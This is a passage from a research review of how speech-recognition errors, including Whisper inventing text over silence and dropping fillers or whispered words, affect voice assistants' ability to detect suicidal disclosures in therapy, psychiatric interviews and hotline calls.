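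Whisper has no such setting and wrote only 2.5% as many fillers as the speakers had said. McGuire raised this to 41% with a prompt that included "um uh", but such prompts also led Whisper to add words that nobody had said. All five systems were versions from 2024 or earlier.

Fine-tuning is a more reliable way to keep fillers. Akinrintoyo and colleagues trained Whisper on about 11 hours of speech, mostly from people with dementia, using transcripts that included every "uh" and "um". On speakers outside the training data, the medium-sized model's WER fell from 39% to 24%, and the share of fillers it transcribed rose from 4% to 70%.

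*CrisperWhisper* (Wagner, Thallinger and Zusag, 2024) is a general-purpose verbatim version of Whisper large-v2, fine-tuned on meetings, read sentences and podcast excerpts containing fillers. WER on verbatim transcripts of meetings fell from 16.8% to 9.7%, while accuracy on read speech changed by no more than one percentage point. Some of the improvement comes from writing the fillers that ordinary Whisper leaves out.

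CrisperWhisper also records when each word begins and ends, so silent pauses can be measured. Whisper's vocabulary usually joins a space to the word after it, so the estimated time of a word can include the pause before it. Wagner and colleagues made the space a separate unit. They divide the first 160 milliseconds of a gap between the neighbouring words and count the rest as a pause. An app could use these times to give the language model the information that the speaker in the invented example was silent for two seconds before "but I'm not", but only if the app had kept recording through the pause.

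## When does speech recognition write words that nobody said?

Speech recognition mostly invents text when nobody is speaking, such as during silence, background noise or a long pause. How often this happens depends on the model and how a developer runs it. In some set-ups, Whisper produces text for every recording that contains no speech. In one test, two current OpenAI services produced no text for the ten clips without speech.

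### How a decoder fills silence

When the audio doesn't favour any word, a decoder relies on how common each word is in its training text. Suppose sentences in that text begin with "thank" ten times as often as with "don't". Silence fits both words equally badly, so the odds stay at 10 to 1 in favour of "thank". Once the decoder has written "thank", the word "you" becomes very likely, and a whole sentence can follow with no support from the audio.

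The correct transcript of silence is empty, so the decoder has to stop before writing a word. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, argues that Whisper is worst at this because it was trained to write fluent text. As a safeguard, Whisper's decoder also estimates the probability that a segment contains no speech, and the standard software can discard the text when this probability exceeds 0.6. But the same network produces both the text and the estimate, so whatever causes an error in the text may also cause one in the estimate.

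Invented sentences are harder to spot than garbled ones. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Careless Whisper* that someone who reads "orchestra violence" can work out that the speaker said "orchestra violins". An invented sentence offers no such clue, and it often follows an accurate transcript of what the person did say. When one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper got most of this right and then added a plausible recipe instruction about softened butter in a mixing bowl. A month later, it added a different one, about egg wash, to its transcript of the same recording.

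Word error rate (WER) doesn't reveal the problem either, because it counts eight invented words the same as eight harmless repetitions of "I".

### Invented sentences in recorded interviews

Koenecke and colleagues studied recordings from AphasiaBank, a research collection of interviews with people who have aphasia and with a comparison group who don't. Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain damage, often from a stroke. People with non-fluent aphasia speak in short sentences and struggle to produce words. Those with fluent aphasia can produce whole sentences, but with wrong words or sounds.

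The researchers cut interviews with 437 people into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each. They ran each segment through OpenAI's Whisper service twice, in April and May 2023. Invented text usually changed from one run to the next, so they looked for segments where the two transcripts differed and contained more words than the speaker had said, then checked those by hand.

Whisper invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The rate was 1.7% for people with aphasia and 1.2% for the comparison group. These rates are probably underestimates, because the method missed any invention that was identical in both runs. Even at 1.4%, a conversation of 50 segments would have about a 50% chance of containing at least one invention, if each segment had the same independent risk.

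Koenecke and colleagues classed the invented text as harmful in 38% of the transcripts that contained it. The harmful text included descriptions of violence or death, made-up names, relationships or illnesses, and imitations of video presenters or website addresses. When one speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added that the boy had killed a number of people.

Long pauses may help explain why transcripts of people with aphasia had more invented text. On average, their segments had no detectable voice for 41% of the time, compared with 15% in the other group. In the researchers' statistical model, a difference of that size raises the odds of invented text by only about 28%, so pauses are at most part of the explanation.

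By December 2023, Whisper invented text in only 12 of the 187 segments where it had done so before, but also in 1 of 250 randomly chosen segments where it hadn't. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI invented nothing in the 187 segments. This is weak evidence that they never invent text, because the researchers had selected those segments for Whisper's failures.

In June 2026, the same five researchers published a broader audit, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026). They compared all six companies' services on 4,342 segments from 321 people with aphasia and 1,843 segments from 216 people without it. This time, a segment was everything a person said before the interviewer spoke again, up to four minutes.

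The audit provides a better comparison between companies, since the researchers didn't choose the recordings because Whisper had made mistakes on them. All six services had a higher WER for people with aphasia than for the comparison group, by 6 to 10 percentage points. The average was 21% for non-fluent aphasia, 13% for fluent aphasia and 7% for the comparison group. The audit can't show how the services have changed since the first study, because its transcripts date from October 2023, two months before the December re-run.

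Mei and colleagues found invented text only in Whisper's transcripts. They confirmed 56 cases by hand, at least 0.9% of the segments, 53 of them from people with aphasia. In their model, the difference in pauses seen in the first audit would raise the odds of invented text by about 74%. Background noise also raised the odds.

The gap between the two groups was much wider than in the first audit, where the comparison group accounted for about half the cases. Segment length may be one reason. Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows and pads shorter recordings with silence. The comparison group's segments averaged 8 seconds in the first audit and 71 in the second, so padding made up much less of the audio Whisper processed in the second audit.

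Mei and colleagues also edited some recordings, for example by adding seconds of silence. Whisper then invented text in 85 edited files from people with aphasia and 65 from the comparison group. The audit doesn't give rates for these files, but the comparison group's 65 cases, compared with 3 in the unedited recordings, suggest that silence can make Whisper invent text even when the speaker has no language disorder.

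Whisper has also invented text in conversations that resemble psychiatric interviews. *Does Whisper Understand Swiss German?* (Dolev, Lutz and Aepli, 2024) describes a test of Whisper large-v3 on about 30 minutes of mock clinical interviews with three women, recorded for training. The researchers were preparing for a suicide-prevention study that would repeatedly interview patients of a Zurich psychiatric clinic.

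Four of the 16 transcripts contained a sentence or fragment that nobody had said. In one conversation, a woman described her mother's death, and Whisper added a partly garbled line that ended "Meine Frau, die ich so sehr liebte" ("My wife, whom I loved so much"). Someone reading only the transcript could conclude that the speaker had lost a wife. Another transcript ended with a subtitle credit that named a real person.

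Dolev and colleagues found no pattern in when Whisper invented text. The invented text appeared when Whisper transcribed whole conversations, although this gave a lower word error rate than transcribing short clips (33% rather than 37%). The sample is too small to give a reliable rate of invention, and the women weren't patients. But the study shows that invented text can fit the emotional tone of a conversation, which makes it easy to believe.

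### Silence, noise and crying

Invented text is easier to count in recordings without speech, because any words in the transcript must be wrong. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 such files, including animal, machine and weather sounds, artificial noise and silence. The model wrote text for 40.3% of them (*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*).

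Two phrases, "thank you" and "thanks for watching", made up 35% of the inventions. The researchers attribute many stock phrases to Whisper's training on video transcripts. Some rarer phrases could alarm someone monitoring a conversation for suicide risk. "I'm sorry" made up 0.77% of the inventions, "bye" 0.56% and "I'm not sure what I'm doing here" 0.54%, or roughly 650 files.

Duration mattered more than the type of sound. When the researchers cut or extended 200 recordings, Whisper wrote text for 52% of them at one second, 12% at ten seconds and 62% at thirty. Whisper often wrote different text for the same sound at different lengths.

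The researchers then took 80 short speech clips that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added other sounds before or after the speech. They detected invented text in 12% of the files with ten seconds of added sound and in 45% with thirty seconds. Most of it was phrases repeated over and over. Adding silence instead also produced invented text, more often stock phrases.

Most voice assistants would end the turn long before thirty seconds of silence. The risk of transcribing words that nobody said is greater when an app records continuously or users hold down a button to speak, because the decoder may receive long stretches of silence or crying.

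In September 2026, Zolkepli reported much higher rates for the same model, Whisper large-v3. It wrote words for 62% of 42 recordings of an empty room, 97% of 600 music clips and 90% of 1,168 other sounds without voices. Counting a stray full stop as text raises the rate to 100% in all three groups.

By contrast, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, found that Whisper invented text at a rate of only 21% on a larger selection from the collection that supplied Zolkepli's other sounds. They left Whisper's no-speech safeguard on, which probably explains much of the difference. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a program that many companies use to run models, doesn't offer this safeguard. Two apps with the same version of Whisper could therefore invent text at very different rates.

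None of these tests gives a result for crying, sobbing or gasping. Barański and colleagues removed files that might contain human voices, which probably excluded most sobs. In one test they kept 90 recordings of other human sounds, and Whisper wrote text for 37% of them. The paper doesn't say what those sounds were. Zolkepli used only sounds without voices. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala don't report results by type of sound.

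The rate for a sobbing person could be higher or lower than for these sounds. Sobs can contain vowel-like sounds, which give the decoder more speech-like input than silence does. Whisper sometimes transcribes a noise as a related word, such as "meow", or "dog" four times for a barking dog. It might transcribe a sob as "oh" or "no", but this is a guess. A mistaken "no" would matter if the assistant had just asked whether the person was safe.

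### Remedies that can delete real speech

One simple remedy is to delete known stock phrases from the transcript. Barański and colleagues built a list of phrases that Whisper had invented more than four times and that are rare in ordinary English. The list leaves out common phrases, so an invented "I'm sorry" or "bye" would stay in the transcript. "I'm not sure what I'm doing here" meets both conditions, so the filter would delete it even if a distressed person had said it. The researchers suggest first checking whether the sounds in the recording match the phrase, which takes more computing.

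A phrase list also misses invented text that isn't on it. When Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested their own list on clips of everyday sounds, the share with invented text fell only from 44% to 39%.

Using a voice activity detector (VAD) to remove silence and noise before decoding works better than cleaning up the transcript afterwards. On speech clips with added sounds, Barański and colleagues measured a word error rate of 104.8% without any remedy, 17.1% after removing repetitions and listed phrases, and 8.0% with the Silero VAD alone. The clips came from a collection of ordinary speech, so this test doesn't show whether the VAD would also remove whispers.

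Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala change the decoder's calculations instead. They took recordings without speech and compared the decoder's internal state when it invented text with its state when it correctly wrote nothing. This gave them a few directions, B, along which the two kinds of state differed most. As the model runs, they replace the state h with

h − α(hBᵀ)B

where α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 1, the formula removes everything in h that lies along those directions. To protect clear speech, they apply it only when Whisper itself estimates at least a small probability (5% for large-v3) that nobody is speaking.

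With this correction, the share of clips with invented text fell from 44% to 8% on everyday sounds and from 76% to 3% on city noise. But Whisper then discarded 2.9% of clearly read audiobook clips and 1.4% of harder ones as containing no speech, compared with almost none before. Faint or tearful speech might be discarded more often, because Whisper is likely to have lower confidence that it is speech. The researchers suggest keeping uncertain segments for a second transcription or human review.

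Retraining can also make a model miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose developers had added recordings without speech to its training data. The retrained model wrote words for only 9% of sounds without voices, but it recognised 41% of short phrases spoken by a synthetic voice, compared with 70% for the original model. It also wrote nothing for 58% of clips containing repeated words or syllables, which is a serious fault for people who stutter or hesitate.

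Zolkepli's own remedy is to train the model to output nothing when there is no speech, but still transcribe the phrases Whisper tends to output when nobody has said them if a voice does say them. The training data combines recordings without speech with 22,845 synthetic clips of those phrases being spoken. Zolkepli trained 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether their training data included the spoken phrases. The models trained with them were better at recognizing such phrases in other synthetic clips in 32 pairs, and produced fewer words from real recordings without voices in 31.

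The best model wrote words for 2% of the empty-room recordings, compared with 62% for the original model, and recognised 83% of the spoken phrases. The original model wrote words for nearly all of a set of noisy real-world clips, and the best model still did so for 48% of them. Its WER on English audiobooks rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, and its average accuracy across 58 languages fell. Zolkepli did not test whispered or tearful speech.

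### Must a system choose between inventing and deleting?

Mansoor and colleagues tested the same systems for both errors, using ten clips of silence or background noise and the 16 whispered messages described earlier. The table compares six ways of running Whisper.

| Whisper set-up | Clips without speech where it wrote text | WER on whispered messages |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-1, whole recording | 10 of 10 | 7.7% |
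| Whisper-1, segments without detected speech removed | 0 of 10 | 23.4% |
| Large V3, all audio | 6 of 10 | 10.1% |
| Large V3, Silero removes silence | 0 of 10 | 51.4% |
| Large V3, TEN removes silence | 2 of 10 | 10.7% |
| GPT-Realtime-Whisper | 0 of 10 | 8.9% |

Whisper-1 is an OpenAI service that transcribes a recording after the speaker has finished. It was the most accurate of the six systems on whispers, but it produced text for every clip without speech, mostly "you" or "Thank you for watching." Removing segments in which a voice activity detector (VAD) found no speech stopped this but tripled the word error rate on whispers. Large V3 with the Silero VAD showed the same trade-off between avoiding invented text and transcribing whispers accurately, although the only text it added to clips without speech was a full stop or "so".

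OpenAI's real-time version avoided both errors, so avoiding one doesn't have to cause the other. GPT-Live-Transcribe, another OpenAI service, also wrote no text over silence, and its WER on the whispers was 8.8%. Qwen3-ASR wrote nothing on the ten clips when it used the more sensitive VAD setting, which had recovered most of its missing whispered words.

Testing ten clips can't rule out that a system occasionally invents text. A system that wrote text on about a quarter of such clips, as Qwen3-ASR did in the larger noise test by Xu and colleagues, would still have about a 6% chance of passing all ten. The Qwen3-ASR result also shows that Whisper is not the only system that invents text.

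GPT-Realtime-Whisper left out 92% of the words in the audiobook sentences when they were replayed in a room with several people talking, while Mansoor and colleagues' own Whisper deployment left out 42%. A service that transcribes a whisper well in a quiet bedroom may still miss what someone discloses in a crowded house.

### False alarms and missed disclosures

Invented text could lead an assistant to infer a risk that isn't there. For example, if someone said "I had a row with my mum" and then cried without speaking, ASR might add "I'm sorry. Bye." The language model could reasonably interpret this as a farewell. It might ask about suicide, which the person could answer, but an automated system might also alert somebody before the person had a chance to explain. Invented descriptions of violence like those Koenecke and colleagues found could have the same effect.

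Speech recognition can also make the opposite error and replace real speech with harmless text. Mansoor and colleagues saw this in two short clips of European Parliament speeches in Spanish, where their Whisper deployment transcribed everything the speaker said as a stock phrase such as "Muchas gracias" ("Thank you very much"). If this happened to a quiet disclosure, the language model would receive only the thanks and might respond to that instead.

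None of these studies measured how often either error occurs in conversations about suicide. The second is probably harder for the assistant to notice, because a polite phrase gives it no reason to check. The speaker would know the reply made no sense, but someone who had just managed to say they wanted to die might take it as indifference and not try again.

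## What has been measured in therapy, psychiatric interviews and crisis calls?

Researchers have measured word error rates (WERs) from about 9% to more than 50% on real therapy sessions and psychiatric interviews. Nobody appears to have published an error rate for real calls to a suicide hotline or an emergency number, although several teams have automatically transcribed hundreds of hotline calls. Unlike the tests on actors and studio whispers, the therapy recordings contain real talk of self-harm, but they come from scheduled appointments rather than emergencies.

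### One hundred therapy sessions

The main figures on speech about self-harm come from Miner, Haque and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the accuracy of automatic speech recognition for psychotherapy*. They ran Google's transcription service on 100 sessions recorded at 23 US college counselling sites between 2013 and 2016, during a trial of ways to train therapists. Each session had a different patient. Their average age was 23, and 87% were female. The researchers compared Google's text with a transcription company's typed transcripts of every session, which included fillers.

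Google's WER averaged 25% and ranged from 8% to 74%. It was almost the same for patients (25%) and therapists (26%). These figures are now out of date. Google's current model had a WER of about 1% on the read passage described earlier, though nobody appears to have published a test of it on therapy sessions.

Miner, a clinical psychologist, also read 20 of the transcripts, chosen at random, and marked every sentence about self-harm or harm to others. There were 97 such sentences, in ten of the 20 sessions.

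| | All speech | Harm-related | Harm-related, patients | Harm-related, therapists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 100 sessions | 97 sentences | 52 sentences | 45 sentences |
| Mean WER | 25% | 34% | 32% | 36% |
| Median WER | 24% | 16% | 13% | 20% |
| Mean semantic distance | 1.20 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Harm-related sentences had a higher mean WER than other speech but a lower median. Half of them had a WER of 16% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 52% to bring the mean up to 34%. Google transcribed many of these sentences almost correctly and garbled others. The comparison with all speech is rough because the 25% WER for all speech is an average across whole sessions, which vary much less than single sentences.

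The difference between 34% and 25% was not statistically significant at the 1% threshold Miner and colleagues had set. The p-value was 0.07, meaning a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if harm-related sentences were no harder to transcribe. Even that probably overstates the evidence, because the test treats the 97 sentences as independent when they came from only ten sessions, and one patient with a poor microphone could account for many of the errors.

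Later researchers sometimes overlook this. Hwang and colleagues, for instance, write that performance on harm-related speech was "significantly lower". The 34% figure also isn't an error rate for suicidal disclosures, because therapists spoke nearly half of the sentences and some may have concerned harm to other people. The earlier paper doesn't report whether anyone was crying or whispering.

Miner and colleagues conclude that the transcripts were probably good enough for research on therapy and for training therapists, but not for monitoring the safety of individual patients. That is fair for the system they tested, because a safety monitor has to work on each sentence, and some sentences had a word error rate of 100%.

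### "Dirt yourself"

The researchers also checked how often Google recognised words from the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, and related medical terms. For the question about thoughts of death and self-harm, the words were "dead", "death", "depression", "died" and "suicide". Patients said these words 103 times, and Google recognised 86 of them. It also wrote one of the words 18 times when the patient had said something else. Across all nine questions, Google recognised 80% of the 1,063 times patients said a listed word.

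Wrongly transcribing "suicide" was therefore about as much of a risk as missing it, if the errors on that word were like those on the rest of its group. The paper's main results don't report the five words separately. "Died" will often have referred to a relative, and many disclosures contain none of the five words.

Some errors changed the meaning of a whole sentence. When someone, presumably the therapist, asked "Do you have any plans to hurt yourself?", Google transcribed the last two words as "dirt yourself". A patient's "yes" would then follow a question that makes no sense. A voice assistant has a record of its own questions, but the same substitution could happen in the user's answer. Another error added violence that the speaker hadn't mentioned, when "appeal" was transcribed as "kill the schools" in a sentence about what the speaker was going to try to do.

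### What semantic distance measures

Because WER does not account for meaning, Miner and colleagues also measured semantic distance, which is meant to capture how far an error moves a sentence from its original meaning. *Augmenting Psychotherapy with AI* (2021), a Stanford HAI article about the research, gives the example "my grandmother is dead". If ASR transcribes "dead" as "dying" or "lying", the WER is 25% either way, but the semantic distance is smaller for "dying" because it is closer in meaning.

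The calculation starts with word2vec, a program that represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector. It learns these from which words occur near each other in a large body of text, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The researchers averaged the vectors of all the words in a sentence and compared the averages for the two transcripts:

semantic distance = | average vector of the human transcript − average vector of the ASR transcript |

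where the bars stand for the length of the difference. Identical sentences have a distance of 0. For comparison, the researchers report an average of 1.14 between a sentence and a human paraphrase of it, 2.97 between random sentences and 4.14 between random words.

Google's transcripts had an average distance of 1.20, about the same as a paraphrase. The average for harm-related sentences was significantly lower, at 0.61 (p < 0.001). Stanford HAI takes this to mean that the software captured the meaning of those sentences quite accurately.

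There is reason to doubt that, because the measure averages word vectors. If ASR replaces one word in a sentence of n words, the average moves by only 1/n of the distance between the two words. "Do you have any plans to hurt yourself" has eight words. Even if "hurt" and "dirt" were as far apart as two random words, the semantic distance would be 4.14/8, or about 0.52. That is less than half the distance of a paraphrase, so the measure would rate "dirt yourself" as a good transcript. Dropping "don't" from a sentence would have a similarly small effect. Opposites such as "live" and "die" can also have similar vectors because people use them in similar contexts.

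This dilution may be one reason why harm-related sentences scored better. Many replies in conversation are only one or two words long, so a single error changes most of the average. Sentences that a psychologist marks as harm-related are likely to be longer, so each error counts for less. Many of them also contained few errors, as the median WER shows. Miner and colleagues didn't test either explanation. Google may have preserved the meaning of most harm-related sentences, but their result can't establish that, and a good average score can hide the few sentences in which one wrong word reversed the meaning.

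### Psychiatric interviews

Three years later, the best commercial service made far fewer errors. *Using HIPAA (Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act)–Compliant Transcription Services* (Seyedi, Griner and colleagues, 2023) compared services on psychiatric interviews with 65 people over video. HIPAA is the US law that protects health records. Of the people interviewed, 47 had a mental health condition, mostly major depression, and 18 were a comparison group.

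Amazon's service had a median WER of 8.9%, Whisper 14.8% and Zoom's live transcription 19.2%. Human transcribers at Rev, a paid service, had a median of 7.6%, so Amazon's service was almost as accurate as they were on these recordings.

The way the researchers made their reference transcript may have helped Amazon. They put the Amazon and Zoom transcripts side by side, highlighted the differences, and had clinically trained reviewers correct the text while listening to the audio. If both systems made the same mistake, it wasn't highlighted, so the reviewers could have missed it. The researchers didn't use Whisper or Rev to make the reference, so where such a mistake remained, a correct transcription from either system would have been scored as an error. Seyedi and colleagues acknowledge that the drafts could have primed the reviewers.

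The researchers also cut silences longer than a second from the recordings before sending the audio to Amazon, Whisper and Rev, and this lowered the error rates. A voice assistant has to deal with such silences as they happen.

Having a mental health condition made no clear difference to error rates. Amazon's median WER was 8.7% for people with a condition and 9.0% for the comparison group, and none of the services showed a significant gap. Hwang and colleagues found a similar pattern in French interviews. Whisper's average WER was 24% for the 41 people at risk of psychosis, 27% for the 11 not at risk and 27% for the 7 in a first episode. Both studies' samples are too small to rule out a moderate difference. Both studies also compared people by diagnosis, and someone with severe depression can give a research interview in a steady voice. Neither study compared the same people when calm and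 when upset.

Seyedi and colleagues sorted the services' errors with a program that assigns words to psychological and grammatical categories. The missing words were mostly fillers, expressions of agreement, pronouns, auxiliary verbs and other short words, along with "all-or-none" words, a category that includes "always" and "never". Few were words for sadness or other negative emotions. The researchers note that the services may have transcribed those words well or that people may seldom have said them. The results for the other categories are also ambiguous, because a common word can account for many errors even if the software nearly always gets it right.

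Getting one short word wrong can change what a disclosure means. In an invented example, "they'd be better off without me" is transcribed as "they'd be better off without it", which could be about a car.

Other clinical recordings have been much harder to transcribe. Pandey, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond word error rate to evaluate automatic speech recognition*, tested 50 speech samples from people with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders and found word error rates of 31 to 58%. The rates varied with the speaker's country of birth and the severity of positive symptoms, which include hallucinations and delusions. An average for the whole group would therefore be a poor guide to the risk of errors for someone with severe symptoms.

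The automatic transcripts also had fewer sentences than the human ones and scored higher on a measure of how closely the words are related in meaning. One possible reason is that a decoder selects likely wording, which makes disorganised speech more orderly. Language measures taken from the automatic transcripts were also more weakly related to the patients' symptoms than those from the human transcripts. Pandey and colleagues discuss how such differences could matter in voice chatbots. If a person disclosed suicidal thoughts during a psychotic episode, the language model might receive text that was inaccurate and seemed calmer than the speech.

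Error rates on therapy sessions can also be well above 9%. *An Automated Quality Evaluation Framework of Psychotherapy Conversations with Local Quality Estimates* (2021) reports a word error rate of 45.8% on 192 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, even after its developers had adapted the system with 100 other sessions. Fillers contributed heavily to the errors. *Automated Fidelity Monitoring of Lay-Delivered Mental Health Interventions Using Large Language Models* reports 34% on ten sessions led by lay counsellors in Kenya, using a small version of Whisper that the researchers had fine-tuned. A larger model might do better, but the leading commercial systems of 2026 have no published results on recordings like these.

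### Calls to hotlines and emergency numbers

Researchers have run ASR on a large amount of speech from hotline recordings, which contain the speech most relevant to this report. They used the transcripts as an intermediate step in estimating callers' suicide risk.

The largest of these studies, from Beijing, is *Deep Learning and Large Language Models for Audio and Text Analysis* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024), which used Whisper to transcribe calls averaging about an hour, from a dataset of 1,284 callers. In Hangzhou, Rao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Automating multi-label crisis detection in psychological support hotlines with pre-trained models*, transcribed 1,057 calls, 526 of them high-risk, with a service from the Chinese company iFlytek and didn't correct the transcripts by hand. Chiba, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs*, used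 an open model called Paraformer to transcribe 154 calls to a Chinese hotline, about 100 hours of audio. None of the three studies reports a transcription error rate.

In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026) analysed 383 calls to Lebanon's only suicide prevention helpline, transcribed by a model from the Whisper family. They say that they didn't measure WER against manual transcripts, and that dialect, broken speech, crying and overlapping voices make the calls hard to transcribe.

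The transcripts must have kept some useful information, because in the Lebanese study a language model that read English translations of them identified 16 of the 18 high-risk calls in the test set. Rao and colleagues found that text was a better guide to risk than the sound of the voice. But a caller who talks for an hour may mention suicide many times, and a model can classify the call correctly even if ASR loses several of those mentions. If someone makes a single short disclosure to a voice assistant and ASR loses it, the model has no other mention to rely on. When a model misses a high-risk call, we can't tell from these studies whether ASR lost the crucial words or the model misjudged them.

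The selection of calls probably also makes ASR look more accurate than it would be across all calls. Rao and colleagues excluded silent calls and those under a minute. Ma and colleagues kept only calls of five to ten minutes, partly to remove wrong numbers, silent calls and immediate hang-ups. This is sensible in a study of risk assessment, but it may remove people who were whispering or crying too hard to speak.

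Chiba and colleagues show that transcripts of such recordings leave out audible sobbing. They used a second model to analyze the audio of each call and add notes such as "trembling voice, obvious sobbing" to the transcript. The notes made the risk ratings slightly more accurate, but with so few calls the improvement could be due to chance. The researchers didn't check whether the words next to a sob were transcribed correctly, which would have been the first direct measurement of ASR on real crying in a crisis.

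Some research on hotlines does not measure transcript accuracy. Imel, Pace and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 193,257 labelled statements from 476 US crisis calls to check whether counsellors had asked about suicide, and judged it by its agreement with human raters. *Acoustic Features for Identifying Suicide Risk in Crisis Hotline Callers* and *Using Voice Biomarkers to Classify Suicide Risk in Adult Telehealth Callers* estimate risk from callers' voices without using their words.

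There is even less evidence on emergency calls. *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues* tests transcription for ambulance crews, using simulated conversations with added noise. *TRIDENT* (2025) proposes a system for sorting emergency calls from speakers with Caribbean accents. It cites earlier research that cut Whisper's WER on Jamaican Patois from 89% to 30% by fine-tuning, but argues that real calls would be harder because the training speech came from broadcasts. Callers are in noisier places and more emotional, and under stress they may shift towards a broader form of their dialect. This shift could matter for anyone who normally adjusts their speech so that software understands it.

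*TRIDENT* does not test this on emergency calls. It cites a related case in which emotion-recognition software was 63% accurate on laboratory speech and 45.6% accurate on real emergency calls. Transcription is a different task, but the drop is a reason not to assume that results from actors will hold for real callers.

### Why the recordings are scarce

Few recordings exist outside the services that make them. According to Stanford HAI, therapy is rarely recorded and even more rarely transcribed. The patients and therapists in Miner and colleagues' study had given written consent as part of the earlier trial, but the dataset is still not public.

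Consent is harder to obtain on a crisis line. The Beijing hotline tells callers in a message, before they reach a counsellor, that it records calls and analyses the data anonymously. A fuller consent process would delay help, and some frightened callers might hang up. Asking for consent afterwards would miss callers who ended the call abruptly or couldn't be reached, and they may include the people at greatest risk.

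Anonymity is another problem. Researchers can remove names from a transcript, but Ma and colleagues point out that nobody can edit a recording so that the voice no longer identifies the speaker. In their study, the audio stayed at the helpline, where software transcribed the calls and removed identifying details. The researchers received only the text, which protected the callers but meant that the researchers couldn't check a transcript by listening to the call.

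The same restriction rules out many of the best ASR systems, which run only on their developers' servers. Getting permission to send recordings there can take months. According to Seyedi and colleagues, Miner's team needed eight months to get a university waiver to use Google's service. ASR changes so quickly that a system may be out of date before the results are published.

Even with permission, someone has to make a reference transcript of what the caller said. Professional transcribers at Rev differed from the reference in about 8 words per hundred on quiet interviews with native speakers. Sobs, slurring and two people talking at once would produce more disagreement. If a good ASR system also made about 8 errors per hundred words, much of its measured error might come from mistakes in the reference.

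Ma and colleagues suggest that a small hand-transcribed sample would be enough to show how accurate their transcripts are. At the $1.50 a minute that Rev charged Seyedi and colleagues, ten hours of English calls would cost $900, so money is probably not the main obstacle. But a helpline could hardly send recordings of its calls to an ordinary transcription company. Its own staff might have to transcribe them, replaying the most distressing moments of each call until they were sure of the words.

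## What does the language model do with a damaged transcript?

A capable language model can often work out what a garbled disclosure meant, but it has little evidence of the meaning when ASR has deleted the disclosure or turned it into an ordinary sentence. No published experiment appears to have compared a language model's replies to accurate and faulty transcripts of the same disclosures. The nearest test used Korean counselling calls, and the less accurate of two recognisers led to somewhat more missed cases and about six times as many false alarms.

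### The argument step by step

The concern about cascaded voice assistants rests on a short argument:

1. The assistant gives a crisis response only if its language model recognises a disclosure in the text it receives.
2. ASR sometimes removes a disclosure or changes what it means.
3. When that happens, the model answers a different message from the one the speaker gave.

Step 1 is slightly too strong, because a model can also respond with concern to general unhappiness or to something the person said earlier. But recognition depends heavily on how plainly the text states the risk, and it can be excellent on plain written text. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) describes a filter from the health company Verily that caught 99% of the crises in Verily's own set of 1,800 examples.

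General-purpose models have done much worse, especially with indirect wording. In *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test of AI for family caregivers, four models detected an average of 36.9% of explicit statements such as "I want to die" and 13.8% of indirect ones such as "don't know how much longer". The test had only 17 scenarios, a language model scored the responses, and newer models may do better. *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the course of a conversation can make language models worse at this task relative to clinicians.

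Hotline research shows a similar pattern. Rao and colleagues found that their model could detect statements such as "I don't want to live anymore" but sometimes missed subtler ones. In the Lebanese study, the best models were better at distinguishing calls about a plan or intent than calls about a wish to be dead. Ma and colleagues suggest that milder suicidal thoughts are harder to distinguish because people express them in much the same words as general distress.

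Speech recognition can do harm by removing only the explicit part of a disclosure. In an invented example, someone says "I want to die, I just can't do another week of this". If the transcript omits "I want to die", the rest could be about a job.

The evidence for step 2 is strong in general but limited for disclosures. ASR has dropped negatives, lost the ends of whispered messages and replaced whole clips with polite phrases, but mostly in speech unrelated to suicide. Whether step 3 follows depends on the kind of damage.

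### Four kinds of damage

The examples in this table are invented.

| Outcome | Speaker says | ASR writes |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled | "I keep thinking about ending my life" | "I keep thinking about end in my life" |
| Deleted | "I've thought about killing myself. Sorry, it's been a long week" | "Sorry, it's been a long week" |
| Replaced | "I want to end it tonight" | "I want to edit tonight" |
| False disclosure | "I want to dye it" | "I want to die" |

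A model can probably recover the garbled disclosure, because "end in my life" is odd English and few other phrases sound like it. Step 3 therefore fails here.

The deletion leaves a complete, ordinary remark, and the model will probably respond with sympathy about the week. Speech recognition is particularly likely to drop short statements. According to the review *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (2026), some studies of clinical ASR found that it often left out brief patient answers such as "can't do".

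If crying had blocked the speaker's nose, the recognizer could transcribe "end it" as "edit", and the model might offer to help with the editing. In the false disclosure, "dye" and "die" sound identical, so only the "it" distinguishes the two sentences. If the person had just mentioned their hair, the model could work out what they meant. Otherwise it should take the text seriously and ask what they meant.

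*Mind the Accent Gap* (Haq, Rudovic and colleagues, 2026) gives real examples of garbling and replacement in banking. Ninety people read out questions about their spending, and a language model used the ASR transcripts to decide what to look up. One recogniser turned "How much have I spent at Tesco last year?" into "Hi Monte Santesco last year". The model did nothing, so a customer would at least know to try again. But when ASR wrote "sixteen" or "six" instead of 60 days, the model confidently gave the spending for the wrong period.

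Word error rate (WER) was a good but imperfect guide to how often the banking model chose the right action. One recogniser had a WER of 49.8% when another person was talking loudly, yet the model still handled 67% of the requests correctly. Most of the errors were extra filler words, and the important words were often still in the transcript.

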